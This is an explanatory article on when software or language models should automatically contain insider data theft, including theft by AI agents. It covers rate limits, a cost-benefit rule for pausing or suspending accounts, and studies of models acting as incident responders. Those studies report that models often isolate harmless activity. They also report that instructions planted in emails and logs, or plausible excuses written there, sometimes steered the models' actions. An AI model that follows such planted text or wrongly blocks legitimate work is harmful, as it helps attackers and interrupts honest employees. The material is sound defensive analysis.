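SANS also asks whether anyone would be paged within an hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, so that is a good time for at least one drill. At Hugging Face, alerts appeared during the intrusion, but the system did not raise their priority as it should have, according to noze. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

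The response time T in the rate-limit formula, r = L / T, should include the measured cut-off time. In the running example, the company assumed that a cut-off would take ten minutes. If a drill shows that one service accepts old access tokens for 90 minutes, the response time there rises from 160 minutes to 240. To keep the loss to 10,000 rows, the company would have to lower that service's cap from 62.5 rows a minute to about 42, or find a faster way to cut access there.

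## When should software be allowed to contain an incident on its own?

Software should contain an incident on its own when waiting for a person would, on average, do more harm than a mistaken stop. A theft that finishes in 100 seconds leaves nobody time to decide, but most alerts are false, and each mistaken stop interrupts somebody's work. One weak alert can justify pausing an export for a few minutes because the pause does so little harm, but suspending an employee requires much stronger evidence.

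### When is a person too slow?

Moore, Shannon and colleagues calculated this limit for computer worms in *Internet Quarantine* (2003). They simulated outbreaks similar to that of the Code-Red worm, which infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001, to find out how quickly a defence would have to react. Their reaction time covered detecting the worm, passing on the warning and starting to block, so it corresponds closely to the response time T.

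They compared two defences. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from a machine known to be infected, so each infected machine needs a new order. Content filtering blocks any message that carries the worm, so one order covers every copy. To keep Code-Red to 1% of vulnerable machines after a day, blacklisting had to start within 20 minutes and filtering within two hours. For a worm ten times as fast, blacklisting had to start within 3 minutes and filtering within 18, even if the defenders accepted infection of 10% of the machines. For one 100 times as fast, filtering had to start within two minutes. During Code-Red, administrators could not routinely intervene in under 24 hours, so the researchers concluded that containment had to be automatic.

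The same reasoning applies to data theft. Rearranging the rate-limit formula r = L / T gives the time available to respond, T = L / r. For a tolerable loss of 10,000 records, the limits are as follows.

| Speed of the theft | Time until 10,000 records are gone | What could stop it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 333 records a minute (under a rate limit) | 30 minutes | An analyst on duty |
| 1,000 a minute (the account manager) | 10 minutes | Software, or an analyst who acts at once |
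| 40,000 a minute (an agent on the model route) | 15 seconds | Software |
| 100 MB a second (an agent on the direct route) | 0.1 seconds | Only a limit that is already in place |

Automatic containment is therefore most useful against thefts of intermediate speed. Stopping even the fastest agent after five seconds would prevent the theft of 95% of the table.

A worm's damage accelerates because every infected machine helps to infect others, whereas a single agent copies data at a roughly constant rate. But both can get around incomplete containment. Moore and colleagues found that when only the 100 best-connected internet providers filtered traffic, a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red still reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines, even if those providers reacted in under a second, because a few routes remained open. Similarly, stopping exports from the sales system within a second achieves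 little if the agent can also read the backup.

Disabling the account manager's account resembles blacklisting, and a helper agent with another account can continue the theft. Blocking all bulk exports of the customer table resembles the other defence. It stops exports from every account at once, including those of honest colleagues.

### What can a mistaken stop cost?

The harm automatic containment can do depends on whose work it stops and when. An agent running payroll may read every employee's bank details on the last day of the month, which looks like theft. If software suspends the agent overnight, people may be paid late. Locking a doctor out of patient records may cause harm that nobody can sensibly price in dollars, so a hospital may decide never to let software do this on its own.

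A suspension also affects the person. An employee who loses all access in the middle of a meeting will probably feel accused, and her colleagues may suspect her of wrongdoing. An apology the next day doesn't fully repair that. Stopping an AI agent does much less harm of this kind if the agent has its own identity. If the agent shares the employee's account, the software has to suspend both.

An attacker can also trigger a lockout. If ten failed sign-ins suspend an account, anyone who knows an employee's username can lock that employee out. A dishonest employee could lock out the security team this way just before starting to export data. Moore and colleagues recognised a version of this problem in blacklisting, where a false detection can cut off an uninfected machine.

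To limit the damage, companies can have the software count only what a signed-in account does, which a stranger can't fake by guessing passwords. Administrators can keep a few closely monitored emergency accounts that the software cannot suspend, and cap the number of accounts it may suspend in an hour. The cap also limits the harm from false alarms. At the end of a quarter, all 300 salespeople may export reports on the same afternoon, and without a cap the software could suspend the whole department.

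### The odds at which acting pays

A simple rule compares the two kinds of cost. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real theft, C the cost of a wrong stop, and ΔL the loss that the company avoids by acting now instead of waiting for a person. Acting saves p × ΔL on average and costs (1 − p) × C, so it pays when:

p / (1 − p) > C / ΔL

The left side is the odds of a real theft. The rule assumes that stopping a real thief costs nothing and that the company cares only about average costs.

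Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts, and each raises one false alarm a year, as in the detection example. The company also has one real theft a year, which raises an alarm too. The odds that an alert is real are therefore 1 in 10,000. If wrongly suspending someone costs $5,000 and stopping the theft saves $500,000, the threshold is 5,000 / 500,000, or 1 in 100, so the odds are 100 times too low. If the software suspended the account after every alert, the company would spend $50 million a year on wrongful suspensions to save $500,000.

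If a pause costs $50, the threshold is 1 in 10,000, the same as the odds of a real theft. Pausing after every alert would cost $500,000 a year and save $500,000, so the company would break even by pausing on the first alert alone.

To justify a suspension, the software needs a second signal that is at least 100 times as likely in a theft as in a false alarm. Suppose the account also reads a canary record in 80% of thefts but in only 0.8% of false alarms. The software would suspend 80 innocent accounts a year, at a cost of $400,000, and save $400,000 on average, so it would again only break even. If only 0.1% of false alarms involved a canary read, it would suspend ten innocent accounts a year, at a cost of $50,000, and the policy would clearly pay.

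The company has to measure the second signal among accounts that have already raised the first alarm. An account that reads an unusual number of rows nearly always reads an unusual number of bytes too, so the byte count adds almost no evidence.

ΔL is easy to overestimate because it counts only the loss from waiting for an analyst, not the total value of the data. If the agent has already sent the whole table away, ΔL is close to zero and a stop mostly adds costs. ΔL is also small when a rate limit is in force. If the $500,000 is the value of all 10 million records, each is worth five cents. At 333 records a minute, the agent can take about 10,000 more records, worth $500, during a 30-minute wait. The threshold for a suspension then rises to odds of 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%, and the threshold for a pause rises to 1 to 10. A company with strict rate limits can leave more decisions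 to people.

The least certain number is how often thefts happen. If the company has one theft every ten years instead of every year, pausing after each alert still costs $500,000 a year but saves only $50,000. Few companies know how often their own employees steal data, since some of these thefts are never discovered. The rule is still useful because it shows which estimate the decision depends on.

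### A graded response

The calculation suggests starting with a cheap action and moving to more disruptive ones only as evidence accumulates. Both the costs in the table and the $500,000 saved by each action are assumptions.

| Action | What happens | Cost of a mistake | Extra evidence needed after the first alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Exports continue at 333 records a minute | $5 | None |
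| Pause | Exports stop for 15 minutes | $50 | None, but only breaks even |
| Require approval | Someone else must approve bulk exports for the rest of the day | $500 | 10 times likelier in a theft |
| Suspend | The employee and her agents lose all access | $5,000 | 100 times likelier in a theft |

Slowing and pausing save that much only if someone uses the extra time. In the account manager's case, people needed 100 minutes after the alert, so a 15-minute pause would have ended long before they decided what to do.

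Each containment action needs an automatic end, or an honest employee may stay blocked because an analyst forgot the case. But if a pause just ends after 15 minutes, a thief's agent can wait and then continue at full speed. It is safer to return the account to the slow rate after the pause until someone has reviewed the case. If nobody reviews it between Friday evening and Monday morning, a daily cap of 1,000 records limits the loss to 4,000 records instead of about 1.26 million.

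When a suspension expires, the software should not restore full access either. If no one confirms the suspension within four hours, for example, the software could lift it but require approval for exports. The employee could then read her email and do most of her work, but she could not export the table without approval.

The reviewer needs to see what triggered the alert, what the software stopped and what the employee was supposed to be doing. The employee needs to know why her export stopped and whom to call. Her explanation may settle the matter quickly if someone else can confirm it, but a thief can write a convincing reply too. The company also learns from each review whether the alarm was false and how much work the stop interrupted, which improves its estimates of p and C.

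A dishonest employee will react differently from an intruder. Pausing her export warns her that somebody may have noticed, and she may delete files or switch to a USB drive. Slowing the export is less conspicuous because business systems are often slow.

### What happens when a language model decides?

Choosing between a pause and a suspension requires weighing several pieces of evidence, which language models can do faster than people. In tests, models often find the real threat but also stop things they should leave alone.

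Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, used four models as incident responders in a simulated company. Each model could search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a computer, block a website or reset a user's account. Meanwhile, a simulated attacker sent a phishing email, used the stolen password, moved to other machines and tried to send data out. Each model was tested in 40 episodes of up to 15 steps.

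| Model | Episodes in which it contained something | Episodes with at least one wrong action | Average step of the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often contained something else as well. Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it waited longer and had the lowest share of episodes with a mistake. Much of that difference arises because it acted less often. Among the episodes in which each model contained something, the share with a mistake was 72% for Sonnet 4.5 (18 of 25), 70% for DeepSeek, 77% for Gemini and 82.5% for GPT-5.2.

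The models checked too little before acting. They looked up trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. Their instructions listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it, which may have made the models more likely to act.

Barnes calls the share of episodes with a wrong action a "false positive rate", but this rate does not measure how often a model would suspend an innocent employee on an ordinary day, because every episode contained a real attack. The test also measured time in steps instead of minutes. The attacker was an outsider with a stolen password, so the results apply best to hijacked accounts.

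The test also shows how an attacker might cause a wrong stop. Some emails and logs contained planted instructions. Obvious instructions rarely worked, but ones written to fit the situation led the models to use planted details, such as a computer's name, in 15% to 25% of episodes.

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) limited how a model could respond to an attack in a small simulated company network. The model could search only a restricted set of records and then had to submit a report in a fixed format. Ordinary software blocked a network connection only after confirming that the report was complete and that the requested action was on an approved list.

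One agent looked for data leaving the network and contained the attack in five of nine trials. In the other four, the model never produced a final report that the software could read. GPT-4o mini wrote an analysis in ordinary prose but no report in all three of its trials. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed once, when it wrote eight intermediate reports but not the final one. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all three trials. A second agent, which looked for the connection the attacker used to control infected machines, succeeded in eight of nine trials.

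In the five exfiltration trials where an agent stopped the theft, the block came 31 to 76 seconds after the software first prompted the model, and no files left the network. The average across both agents was 45 seconds. The paper also gives average durations of about 224 to 949 seconds, but these cover the whole simulation, including the attack. The shortest of these averages comes from the three trials in which GPT-4o mini never blocked anything and the attack ran to completion, so it is not evidence of a fast response.

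The 31 to 76 seconds also exclude detection time, because timing began after an alarm had gone off. In that time, an agent stealing data at 100 MB a second would copy 3.1 to 7.6 million records. Barbieri and colleagues ran no trials without an attack, so their test cannot show how often a containment agent would block legitimate work.

Newer models have not removed the trade-off. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared human review with automatic containment in a simulated 200-person company, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The experiments used Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, and one of the five attack scenarios was abuse of privileged access by insiders.

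| | A person reviews every alert | The model contains or closes alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

The model was faster but contained about half as many attacks, partly because it closed alerts about real attacks. The medians cover different sets of attacks, and the human delays came from an assumed distribution rather than from timing analysts at work.

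Of the 16 actions a day the model triggered, two hit harmless activity that resembled an attack, such as an engineer dealing with an emergency. Requiring the model to be more confident before acting only reduced the errors to 1.3 out of 14 actions a day. At $5,000 each, two wrong isolations a day would cost this company of 200 people $3.65 million a year. Automatic containment would have to prevent more than seven $500,000 thefts a year to cover that cost. The simulation contained far more attacks than a real company would see, so a larger share of the actions would probably be wrong in practice.

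### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

A fixed rule might pause any account that exports more than 1,000 records a minute. It can act consistently and almost immediately, and a company can test it on last year's logs before switching it on. But it doesn't account for the reason for the export, and an employee who learns the limit can stay just below it.

Rules also tend to miss attacks that their writers didn't anticipate. Canale found that his complete detection system caught 113 of 128 attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. The system's last stage was a language model, but it could evaluate only the alerts that earlier stages had raised.

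A model can take more context into account. In one of the *PocketAgents* trials, a server was sending both normal monitoring data and the attacker's traffic to the same address. GPT-5.2 distinguished them by program and port and requested a block on only the harmful connection. A rule that blocked the whole address would have stopped the monitoring too. A more specific rule could have done what the model did, but someone would have had to write it beforehand.

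A model's judgement is also easier to influence. Canale found that crude commands hidden in the logs seldom worked on the models he tested, but a plausible explanation for suspicious activity sometimes did. A dishonest employee is well placed to supply one, since she knows which projects and emergencies her colleagues would find believable.

The two methods work best in sequence. A fixed rule can pause the export within seconds, and the model can then investigate while no data is leaving. If the model takes 45 seconds, an honest user is delayed by that long, but without the pause an agent could copy 4.5 million records in the same time. A person then uses the model's findings to decide on any suspension.

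Fixed rules can also limit which alerts the model can dismiss. When Canale let Gemini 4 judge every alert, it left 12 of 39 detected attacks without an alert. In his complete system, a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model judged only 25 of 127 detected attacks. It left none of those 25 without an alert, but it did leave four attacks without one in a second set of simulations.

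Models may be more useful for writing rules than for making each decision. Xiao and colleagues report that the rules their system wrote after an incident were nearly as effective as rules written by developers. A person can take time to review such a rule, and ordinary software can then apply it at full speed.

### What do products promise?

Commercial products already combine automatic and human decisions. Microsoft says its automatic attack disruption, introduced in 2023, stops attacks in progress, such as ransomware and business email fraud, without waiting for a person. These attacks involve outsiders or hijacked accounts. An employee who exports records through her own account may show none of the same signs.

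In November 2026, Microsoft announced Perception, a wider system of security agents. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*, Perception's response procedures can start automatically when an incident meets conditions the customer has set, but the customer's staff must approve high-impact actions. This resembles a graded response, although the protection depends on which actions the customer classes as high-impact. If suspending an account is one of them, someone must be available to approve it, including overnight.

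Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* reports that Microsoft Defender will also be able to restrict connections or permissions by itself when a computer with a known security flaw is under attack. It removes the restrictions once the customer installs the permanent fix, and administrators can lift them earlier or exempt particular devices. The feature is designed to stop break-ins, and insiders already have access, but the same automatic expiry would suit a paused export.

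The control most relevant to insiders limits which AI agents employees can run, before any theft begins. Microsoft says administrators can now find 60 types of AI agent on employees' Windows computers, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and restrict those their company hasn't approved, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026). This could stop the account manager from using a personal agent on her work computer. It would not stop her from misusing an approved one, and a list of known agents would probably not cover a script she had written herself.

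These are the vendor's descriptions of what its software is designed to do. To apply the decision rule, a customer also needs to know how often the software would stop legitimate work. The customer can measure this by having the software record its decisions for a while without carrying them out. According to Clubic, Microsoft's new feature for vulnerable computers similarly uses 90 days of real activity to simulate the consequences of preventive restrictions, which an administrator must then approve before they take effect.

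If a company with 10,000 accounts ran such a trial for 90 days and found no wrong suspensions, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 12 a year, which would cost at most $60,000. This assumes that mistakes occur independently and at a steady rate. The company would also need to test the software with staged thefts from ordinary employee accounts, since software that never suspends anyone would pass the first test. A 90-day trial may also miss the busiest days of the year, when honest employees export the most data.
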